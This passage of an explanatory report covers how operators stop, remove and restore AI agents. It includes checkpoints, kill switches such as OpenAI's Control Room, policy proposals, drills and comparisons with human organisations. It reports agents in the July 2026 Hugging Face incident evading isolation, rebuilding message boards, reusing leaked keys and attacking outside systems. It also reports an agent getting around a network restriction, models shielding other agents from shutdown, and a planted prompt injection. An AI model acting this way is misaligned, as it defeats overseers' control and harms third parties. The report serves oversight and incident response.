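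Tasks that the removed agent delegated need particular care. The search agent may finish its fee comparison and send it to a researcher that no longer exists. The operator should either cancel the task or name another agent to receive the result. Cancelling is safer if the request came from the planted page, and naming another recipient is better if the team still needs the comparison.

Frequent saving limits the loss from an unplanned removal. If an agent saves its progress every T minutes and may stop at any moment, it loses T/2 minutes of work on average. If each save takes c minutes and such losses occur every M minutes on average, the share of working time spent on saving and on redoing lost work is approximately

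c/T + T/(2M)

The total time spent saving and redoing lost work is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2cM), where c is the time each save takes and M is the average time between losses. With one-minute saves and a loss every 50 hours, the best interval is about 77 minutes, and saving and redoing work together take about 2.6% of working time.

### What a checkpoint brings back

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can resume, and it can restore only what it includes. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, a checkpoint includes an agent's state, messages, pending actions and records of its permissions. It leaves out tasks still running and the state of outside services. AgentRewind, one of the systems reviewed in *Safe to Resume?* (2026), saves an agent's context together with its working environment. Otherwise, a restored agent might have notes that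 no longer match its files.

Restoring a checkpoint brings back any fault saved in it. Suppose an agent saves its state every hour, and the operator notices contamination three hours after it began. The latest three checkpoints are contaminated, so the operator has to restore the one before them, which on average loses three and a half hours of work. Saving every ten minutes would only reduce the loss to three hours and five minutes, because most of it comes from the delay in noticing. The operator also needs to have kept checkpoints from more than three hours ago.

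An agent restored from even a clean checkpoint can repeat actions it has already taken outside the system. In *ACRFence* (2026), researchers restored a coding agent to a point just before an irreversible action that it had already taken. All ten restored runs repeated the action, while none of ten runs without a restore did. A payment service may reject a second request with the same reference number, but a restored agent can write a new request with a new number, which the service then treats as a separate payment.

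*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when it is unclear whether a payment went through, leaving its status open until there is evidence from the service is safer than sending it again. *Always-On Agents* describes another safeguard, in which the system records the result of each outside action and gives the restored agent that result instead of repeating the action. The record has to be kept outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint would erase it.

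Old permissions can return in the same way. *ACRFence* describes a manager's approval that allows an agent to delete something once. If the operator restores a checkpoint from before the deletion, the agent may have an unused approval again. When *Agent libOS* starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it guards against this by discarding pending actions, rechecking the agent's permissions, and dropping any that have expired or been revoked.

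The restored agent can also pick up the fault again from the original source. If the researcher returns to a clean state but still has the planted web page on its reading list, it may save the same poisoned notes. The operator should block the page and quarantine the old notes before restarting the researcher.

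## How are agents stopped in practice, and what is disrupted?

An operator can clean up after a faulty agent only once it has stopped. The operator can end the agent's process, block its access to a model, cancel its credentials or cut its network connections, but each of these leaves something running. Stopping one agent may also not be enough. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI shut down a whole test and then stopped all work on the family of research models mainly responsible. Security companies now sell tools for stopping single agents, but nobody seems to have publicly measured how well the other agents' work holds up afterwards.

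### Four places to stop an agent

An agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The two often run on different machines, so an operator can intervene in several places. The table shows how this applies to the coder in the online-shop team.

| Where the operator intervenes | What ends | What may keep running |
| --- | --- | --- |
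| The coder's process | The harness, which sends requests to the model and runs its tools | Programs the coder started on other machines, and timers that start it again |
| Its access to a model | New decisions | The harness, and any script the coder has already started |
| Its credentials | New actions that need those accounts | The harness and the model, along with any access that needs no credentials |
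| Its network connections | Messages and the use of outside services | Work on the same machine, and jobs already sent elsewhere |

An agent that loses only its credentials or network connections can look for another way to do its task. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but a newer, more persistent model often kept trying. For an agent like that, it is safer to also end the process or block the model.

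The operator also has to choose how much to stop. The software company MuleSoft has a tool that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). With a larger stop, the operator needs to know less about which agent is at fault, but more healthy work is interrupted. The largest such stop is still a proposal. In 2024 the think tank Center for a New American Security suggested AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, so withdrawing the authorisation would stop every agent on those chips.

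### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate. About 1,200 of them found one another through a shared service for installing software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

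Many of these agents had impossible tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation together show what stopped and when:

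| Date (2026) | What stopped | What continued or came back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Nothing. Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could go on | The test, and the agents' use of the shared service |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the shared service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board by 8 July |
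| 12 July | Many agents' runs ended, for unknown reasons | Other agents continued the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off access to its systems | Agents kept running inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked it from running again | Some other work on the family of internal research models behind most of the attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down all work on that family | One little-used version, until OpenAI found it and shut it down on 29 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate model with a smaller part in the attack, stayed in use |

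Taking the shared service offline on 5 July removed the agents' message board, but agents created a new one about 63 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed. The model may therefore have learned to look for such a channel, in which case deleting messages and restarting agents would not have been enough to prevent a new board.

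On 19 July, agents running a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### Would removing the coordinators have worked?

OpenAI's account of its response describes no attempt to stop individual agents while the rest of the test continued. This would have been slow by the time of the attack, because stopping 700 agents at one a minute would take nearly 12 hours, and other agents could join in the meantime. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part in it.

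An operator might have tried to remove only the coordinators. The most prominent one joined about ten hours after the main board began and succeeded the agent that had set up the board. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 20% of all task assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. These figures come from a record of messages, so they can't show how the other agents would have responded to its removal. They suggest that by 11 July most of the coordination no longer depended on this agent.

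The events of 12 July are the nearest thing to a removal test. A large group of agents ended at about the same moment, and by that morning every central coordinator that METR had identified was gone. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply but did not stop. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents took more credentials from Hugging Face's servers that afternoon and downloaded its source code early the next day.

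It is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators. Many ordinary agents ended at the same time, and METR thinks the attack also slowed because it had produced little that helped with the scoring program.

Some agents could also affect others after their own runs had ended. METR found that agents had set up automatic signals that sent information back to the board after they finished. Finished agents' messages also stayed on the board for others to read. When an experiment was risky, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, since those agents had less to lose.

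Hugging Face could not stop any of the agents because they ran on OpenAI's machines. It could only block them from its own systems. This worked, but the agents remained free to act elsewhere until OpenAI intervened a week later.

### Pausing whole classes of work

OpenAI's later pauses covered types of work rather than particular agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet right after the incident. It restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs that used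 Astra, its next major model.

A broad pause works even when nobody knows which agents are involved, but it also stops many uninvolved agents. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents in the July test, stopping the test would have interrupted about 16 uninvolved agents for each of the 1,200 on the main board. The interruption matters little in a test that OpenAI can repeat, but it would matter much more if the agents were processing hospital records.

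OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it didn't say how much work it had lost. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If total computing is fixed, that leaves about 83% (1/1.2) for the work itself.

OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September, the second such pause, after an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff had received an alert within 15 minutes but had taken two and a half hours to stop the agent's run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

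### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, which stops research jobs by cutting off their access to a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which links it to an approved case for why the job is safe.
2. The job sends this identifier with every request to a model.
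3. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The software then rejects the job's requests, whichever model they are for.

OpenAI says a stop takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking them on every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

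The 35 seconds don't include noticing the problem or deciding to act, which usually take far longer. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, the stop would take effect after about an hour, and Control Room would account for only 1% of the delay. (OpenAI also lets the monitoring system order some stops itself.)

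OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert might have prevented the attack, but only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

The job's own program can keep running after a stop, as CIOL notes in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, but it can't get any more output from a model. A bug in the researcher's program therefore can't prevent the stop. But a script that an agent has already started may keep running, so an operator may need to end the process too.

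A stop applies to a job, which may include many agents. If the faulty agent shares an identifier with healthy ones, stopping it also cuts off their access to the model. If the agents involved belong to several jobs, as in the Hugging Face incident, someone has to find and stop each job. OpenAI is developing tools that would stop tests by type of agent, task or workload.

Control Room can itself cause a common-cause failure. If it goes down, the software rejects every request to the research models it covers until the service returns. OpenAI chose this design because otherwise an attacker could restore a stopped agent's access by disabling Control Room. However, it also means that a fault in Control Room can halt research that has nothing wrong with it. At launch, this rule covered work on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest of its research within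 days. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the service that OpenAI sells to developers, which have separate controls.

Clubic reports that other jobs continue normally when one stops. No independent body has published a check of the system, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

### Does everything else keep running?

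Several security companies sell similar controls to businesses. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch ends an agent's process, prevents it from restarting and cuts its access to the customer's network. It is already on sale, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the other companies that have developed kill switches. On 28 September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which monitors and quarantines agents at the hardware level.

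JetStream Security makes the strongest claim about the agents that remain. In Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, its chief executive says that customers can stop one system "and everything else keeps running". The company reasons that each agent has its own permissions, so revoking one agent's doesn't affect the others. Separate permissions would prevent the failures that shared access keys can cause.

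Even with separate permissions, the agents still depend on one another's work. If the operator stops the coder, the tester's process keeps running but has no new program to test. JetStream's claim may therefore be true of the agents' processes but false of their work. The announcement includes no measurement of either.

Experiments on teams of agents give reasons to doubt the broader claim. In *PublicAgent*, the team often produced nothing useful without the agent that found the data. In Zhan and colleagues' tests with scripted workers, cancelling only the faulty agent preserved most of the healthy work. That sounds close to what JetStream promises, but harmful actions still went through in most runs.

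The claim is more plausible when agents work separately. A company might have one agent that answers customers' questions and another that checks invoices. If they share no files, accounts or tasks, stopping one should have little effect on the other.

These tools also can't help until someone knows which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that identifying the agent is harder than stopping it. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring support his claim. The monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, Axios reports. An operator who can't tell which agent is responsible may have to stop them all. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspention".

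Organisations would reduce that risk by working out beforehand what they can safely stop. At a workshop in May 2026, Saul (2026), who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advised organisations to map each system's accounts and flows of data. They can then identify what they could isolate without breaking services in use, and weigh isolation against the consequences of doing nothing. They also need to decide who may order a stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that for agents built into business software, this could be either the vendor or the customer's head of technology.

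### Official guidance and proposed laws

On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. Their guide covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It recommends building ways to block or terminate agents quickly and having a policy for shutting them down if monitoring fails, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

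The guide also recommends that, after a stop, companies preserve the models and their environments as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting any agents, they should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. In early July, OpenAI's agents were using the rebuilt service for messages within three days, which shows why this matters.

The guide's definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This excludes the planted instruction in the online-shop example, although the operator would still have to stop the researcher and clean up after it. Mitiga's chief operating officer criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the guide's list of things to monitor omits accounts and credentials, through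 which most business agents act. His company sells security services and so has an interest in the subject, but credentials are one of the four main places to stop an agent.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

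The bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test.

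A separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in advanced AI models. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) that Paul was concerned about the effects on services that rely on AI, such as software that analyses prescriptions. Slowing the AI down could harm these services less than shutting it down, because they could handle urgent requests first.

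### Drills that stop agents as a team

An organisation can find out what stopping an agent would disrupt by trying it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders agents to stop and checks that they can no longer access its systems or take any other action. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough proof, because its harness may still be able to use tools.

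The article argues that organisations should run these drills while agents work as a team. A drill with one agent can't show whether a teammate will restart it, pass it new credentials or take over the task the operator wanted to end. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in 2026 that models may act to protect other agents from shutdown.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play exercise in which participants respond to a crisis involving a fictional AI system. The exercise can show whether people know who may order a stop, but not whether the stop works.

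A live drill could measure:

- the time from the order to the agent's last action;
- the number of actions it takes in that time;
- which of its accounts, scripts and delegated tasks are still active afterwards;
- how much of the other agents' work gets finished, compared with a run without a stop;
- how long the team takes to recover, and how many actions it repeats.

Comparing the work with a normal run would fill the gap in the evidence about "everything else". Suppose a team has 40 tasks, of which ten need the researcher, and the operator stops the researcher early in the drill:

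| Tasks | Total | Finished in a normal run | Finished in the drill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need the researcher | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Don't need the researcher | 30 | 29 | 23 |

The team finishes 13 fewer tasks. Seven of those needed the researcher. The other six were unrelated to its work, and were perhaps lost because the orchestrator kept sending requests to an agent that no longer existed. The team still finishes 23 of the 29 unrelated tasks (about 79%). Results vary between runs, so the organisation would need to repeat both the drill and the normal run before relying on this figure.

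It could then compare stopping one agent with stopping the whole team, and compare blocking the model with ending the process. This would be safest in a copy of the system, with test accounts and no real payments.

Even if 60 independent drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Healthy agents may also be easier to stop than faulty ones, so some drills should include an agent instructed to keep working after it is ordered to stop.

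## Where does the comparison with human organisations hold, and where does it fail?

Experiments that remove AI agents are rare, but people often leave organisations. Researchers have measured the effects when scientists die, programmers quit, and police or armies remove a group's leaders. These results help to predict which agents a team can't easily lose. They are less useful for predicting how the team recovers, because an operator can copy an agent, read its records and restart it. Most of this evidence comes from real losses, though much of the work on criminal networks uses simulations.

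### Scientists who lost a collaborator

People often leave a team because of how it is doing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their departure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. From 10,349 leading life scientists in the US, they identified 112 who had died unexpectedly while still active in research. They followed the dead scientists' coauthors at US medical schools, 5,267 scientist-coauthor pairs in all, and compared them with similar scientists whose star coauthors had not died.

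After a star scientist died, their coauthors' yearly output, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals, fell by about 8%. The drop was smaller, but still present, when the researchers left out papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant and showed no sign of reversing. The delay makes sense if the coauthors could keep working through the star's last ideas and felt the loss fully only when they next applied for a grant.

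Coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most, about 12%. Neither working in the same place as the star nor the star's connections to the main funding agency made a clear difference. Coauthors of stars with the highest betweenness lost somewhat more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. An operator who ranks agents only by their place in the communication graph could miss this kind of loss.

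A later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that scientists who had never worked with the star increased their output in the star's field by 8% on average after the death, according to the abstract quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the field. The first study covered only coauthors, so it can't show whether the field as a whole lost anything. A dominant agent could hold back a team in a similar way if the others defer to its answers.

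### Work that only one person understands

A software project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it from records of who wrote what. They identified a small group of developers who were the main authors of at least half of a project's files, and treated them as the core developers.

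Of 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% had a truck factor of two. In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left. Of those, 128 (41%) survived by attracting at least one new core developer, usually only one.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them less popular, and found much worse results. About 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer.

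Part of the gap may come from how the two studies define a departure. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still contributing at least a year later. Nourry and colleagues appear to have counted anyone who had contributed nothing for a year, which would include developers on projects where all work had stopped. Some of those projects may have been complete, so the 27% doesn't show that the rest ended because they lost their core developers.

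The truck factor can also exaggerate the danger of losing people. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) reports a survey in which the developers of only 39% of the systems agreed that their project would be in trouble without the people the method had picked.

### Key members of criminal and armed groups

Police who arrest a key member of a criminal network are in a similar position to an operator who wants to stop a harmful group of agents. *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) reconstructed a Dutch cannabis-growing network from police intelligence and arrest records covering 2008 to 2012, then simulated removing members. Two strategies targeted well-placed people, two targeted people with valuable skills, and one chose people at random. The simulations used three rules for how the remaining members filled the gaps.

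Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) found that none of the disruption strategies broke up the criminal network, and some made it more efficient. The original network may have been inefficient because nothing had forced it to reorganise. Greater efficiency also made the network more exposed, which could help the police later. But the researchers wrote the recovery rules themselves, so the study shows only how such a network could recover.

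Berlusconi (2021) studied a real drug-trafficking network. Police arrested a key member in the middle of their investigation and monitored the others for another year. The remaining members became more cautious, which made them somewhat less efficient, but they continued to work together.

Larger operations can also have short-lived effects. In 2020, police in France, the UK and the Netherlands arrested more than 800 people in Operation Venetic. According to *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), Dutch authorities reported massive drug seizures within months, and UK drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels. Seizures are an imperfect sign of recovery, since they also rise when police search harder.

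The evidence on armed groups is more divided, and political scientists have reached little consensus, according to Good Authority. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. After successful attempts, military campaigns against the insurgents were more likely to end quickly, and insurgent attacks were more likely to decrease. Good Authority reports that the study covered 119 attempts in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Comparing successes with failures is a better test than comparing targeted groups with untargeted ones, because governments may choose their targets partly by how weak a group already is.

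Jenna Jordan studied over 1,000 removals from 180 terrorist groups. According to *No Silver Bullets* in Texas National Security Review, she emphasises that groups survive removals better if they have an organised bureaucracy, popular support and a shared ideology. Price found that the effect of removing a leader shrinks as a group gets older, possibly to nothing.

Older groups also coped better with losing members in the other studies. Software projects that survived the loss of their core developers were older on average than those that didn't, and Duijn and colleagues recommend disrupting criminal networks early.

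### What carries over to agents

Groups of people and teams of agents both depend heavily on certain members, but often for different reasons. In Lu and colleagues' tests, removing the orchestrator did far more damage than changing its model. The team needed an orchestrator, but another competent model could fill the role. When the scientists died, their coauthors lost a particular person's ideas, and appointing someone else to the same post would not bring those ideas back.

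Missing permissions can hold up a replacement in both human organisations and agent systems. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned projects and found that the main obstacles were lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the project's files. Similarly, a replacement agent that can read all the code still can't finish the job if only the removed agent could publish the program. The operator can avoid this by keeping the power to grant permissions outside the team of agents.

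An operator could also estimate a truck factor for agents. Suppose that in a project of 20 files, the coder is the main author of 12, the researcher of five and the tester of three. The coder accounts for 60%, so the truck factor is one. Losing the coder might not stop the work, because another agent may be able to continue from the files. Operators can best use authorship to choose which agents to remove first in a leave-one-out test.

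People can take over one another's roles more easily if they already know several jobs. In the Dutch police data that van Elteren and colleagues used, each person had between one and nine roles. A general-purpose model can both write and test programs, so an agent may have the skill for another role but lack the tools and instructions for it. For example, the orchestrator in *PublicAgent* often failed to cover for a missing specialist.

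The advantage of age probably doesn't carry over directly to teams of AI agents. Older armed groups tend to have an administrative staff, written rules and a clear line of succession, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*. A human group may need years to develop these, but the designers of an agent team can write the rules and name the successors before the team starts, so a new team could be as well prepared as an old one.

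### An operator can copy an agent

Scarce skill explains much of the damage when human groups lose a member, but it matters much less for AI agents, because an operator can start another copy of the same model with the same instructions almost at once. A human project that loses its only core developer has to wait for a volunteer and may never find one. Copying also makes it easier for harm to return. A forgotten timer can restart a stopped agent, whereas an arrest takes a person's skills out of the network.

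A copy that replaces a removed agent has the model's skills but not the agent's experience, so it may repeat work whose results the agent never wrote down. An agent that has worked on one project for months may therefore be harder to replace than a new one, even if both run on the same model.

### An operator can read an agent's records

When a star scientist died, coauthors couldn't look up ideas the scientist had never written down or mentioned. An operator can log all of an agent's messages and tool calls, and can restore its saved state from a checkpoint. Less knowledge therefore has to be lost when the agent is removed, and the operator can check what it did before deciding which of its work to keep.

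The best evidence against relying on records comes from human organisations. An open-source project on GitHub keeps earlier versions of its files for anyone to read, yet 73% of the projects that lost their core developers in Nourry and colleagues' study attracted no new core developers. A good record is of little use if nobody takes up the work. Agents have an advantage here, because an operator can give a replacement the time and permissions that human volunteers lacked.

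Reading the records can still be slow. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack took days, even with AI agents reading the transcripts. In an emergency, an operator may have to remove an agent before anyone has read enough to know what it was doing.

### The remaining agents may share the fault

When a company dismisses an accountant for theft, it usually has little reason to think that its other accountants are stealing. But if ten AI agents run on the same model and the fault is in the model, removing one agent leaves nine with the same fault, and replacing it with a copy brings the number back to ten. This is a more serious version of the problem of correlated errors in voting teams.

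Groups of people can share a fault too. If a bonus scheme rewards sales staff for misleading customers, firing one of them leaves the incentive in place. Agents running on the same model don't always share a fault, because they have read different things. In the online-shop team, only the researcher had read the planted web page.

An operator can test which explanation is right, in a way that an employer can't. The test is to give the faulty agent's task to several fresh copies that don't have its memory. Suppose the operator thinks at first that the fault is equally likely to be in the model or in the agent's memory. If it is in the model, each copy will fail 60% of the time, and if it is in the memory, each will fail 5% of the time. After n copies have all succeeded, the probability that the fault is in the model is

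0.4ⁿ / (0.4ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)

This is 30% after one success and about 1% after five. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the other agents are safe. The calculation holds only if the copies' results are independent and the test reproduces whatever triggered the fault. A copy may pass because the test left out the planted page.

### Agents can act before a manager responds

The coauthors' output took years to fall, which would give a human organisation time to find a successor, but a team of agents waiting for a missing message can start to fail within minutes. Harm can also spread quickly. An agent that acts every ten seconds will take 360 actions if staff need an hour to notice a problem and decide what to do, so limits on what an agent can do need to be in place before anything goes wrong.

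Responses can also be slow because people decide not to act on an alert. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue, so a faster way to stop agents would not have helped at that point.

Speed can also help a team recover, because a new agent can read a handover note and start work much faster than a new employee could. Whether speed helps or hurts the team depends on whether the operator has automated the replacement of agents as well as their work.

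### Agents may lack informal ties

People often fill a gap without a manager's help, by asking a former colleague or a friend of a friend. The dead scientists' closest coauthors seem to have done some of this. Their output without the star rose by about 6%, although the estimate is imprecise and the rise offset only part of their loss.

Van Elteren and colleagues built this kind of repair into a simulation fitted to the Dutch police data. People could form new ties only with their contacts and their contacts' contacts, yet many networks returned to their earlier state after arrests. Of the arrest strategies, arresting people with high betweenness reduced crime the most, but the effect faded.

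Agents can't repair a team this way if their links are fixed, so the gap stays open until the orchestrator or the operator fills it.

The Hugging Face incident is a strong counterexample to the claim that AI agents don't form informal ties. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate built their own message board and replaced the coordinator that had set it up. No designer had planned these ties, so an operator shouldn't assume that agents will use only the links they were given.

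### Deterrence and morale

Removing one person can change the behaviour of people who never worked with them. Suppose someone expects to gain 10 from a crime and to lose 40 if caught. If they think the chance of being caught is 10%, their expected gain is 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6, so the crime seems worthwhile. If a neighbour's arrest raises their estimate to 30%, the expected gain falls to 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, and the crime no longer seems worthwhile.

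In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on an online drug market, using records of 16,847 purchases among 7,295 users. Flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more buyers than removing its most important members when the attack affected only a small part of the market. Removing important members worked when the attack was large.

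Fear of getting caught can also make a group harder to stop. The simulated people in van Elteren and colleagues' model weigh that risk against the gains from working together. Under pressure, networks can split into smaller, more specialised groups that are harder to watch and sometimes more active, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025).

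Shutting down an agent has no such effect on agents that don't know about it. Unless the shutdown appears in their messages, instructions or tool results, nothing has changed for them. An operator who removes one agent as a warning to the rest should therefore expect no benefit. Equally, the team shouldn't work less hard because a colleague has gone, and there should be no revenge. (Revenge may be less common among people than one might expect. A policy brief on Johnston's research from the Belfer Center reports little evidence that killing or capturing insurgent leaders provokes it.)

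Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz who studied shutdowns found that agents may respond when they learn of a planned removal. A model trained on human writing may simply reproduce what people do in such situations, so this doesn't show that agents feel loyalty to one another. Either way, it is safer for an operator not to announce a shutdown to agents that might interfere with it.

### People and GPT-4 in the same game

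*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game about sharing a resource. The players collect apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, but a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each player does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group does best if everyone holds back.

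One disruption was a bot that picked apples without restraint throughout every game. The other made apples vanish one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing. The three frequencies and three probabilities gave nine scenarios, which each group played in order of difficulty. Between games, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons in memory.

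Some groups could communicate. People sent voice messages of up to ten seconds, and the agents wrote messages of up to 50 words.

The researchers scored each group on four measures: the apples available, the trees left, how equally the players shared the apples, and how long each player waited between apples. For each measure, let T₀ be the time before the disruption, T₁ the time from then until the worst point, and T₂ the time from the worst point to the end. Let a₁ and a₂ be the group's average performance in the last two periods, as a share of a baseline without disruption. The score is then

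(T₀ + a₁T₁ + a₂T₂) / (T₀ + T₁ + T₂)

(The published formula has integrals in place of the averages a₁ and a₂, but only averages give a score of 1 to a group that matches the baseline throughout.) Suppose a game lasts 250 steps, with the disruption at step 50 and the worst point at step 100. A group that averages 70% of the baseline during the decline and 80% afterwards scores (50 + 35 + 120) / 250 = 0.82.

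The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

The paper presents the scores as heat maps and describes the pattern in words:

| Group | Resilience as disruptions grew | Effect of communication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | High and stable | A modest improvement |
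| GPT-4 agents | Fell sharply without communication | A clear improvement, though scores still dropped when apples vanished often and in large numbers |

People also left more apples and trees behind than the agents did. People and agents collected apples at similar rates, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people left the last apple on a tree while the agents took it.

The researchers then made the game four times as long and slowed the regrowth. Only people played this version, because the GPT-4 groups had used up all the apples before the shorter game ended. When the players could communicate, every group scored above 0.79 and about 60% of the trees survived.

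These results don't show how either kind of group copes when a member disappears, because no player left the game and the bot was a faulty agent that stayed. The comparison also depends on a single baseline shared by all the groups, taken from the middle of their results without disruption. A group that managed its apples badly even when undisturbed would therefore get a low resilience score. As with the score R, it would be better to report undisturbed performance separately.

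People saw the game on a screen, while a program turned each agent's view into text, so some of the agents' mistakes may have come from a poor grasp of where things were. The two groups' messages also differed greatly in content and style, but the people spoke Spanish and the agents wrote English, which could account for part of the difference.

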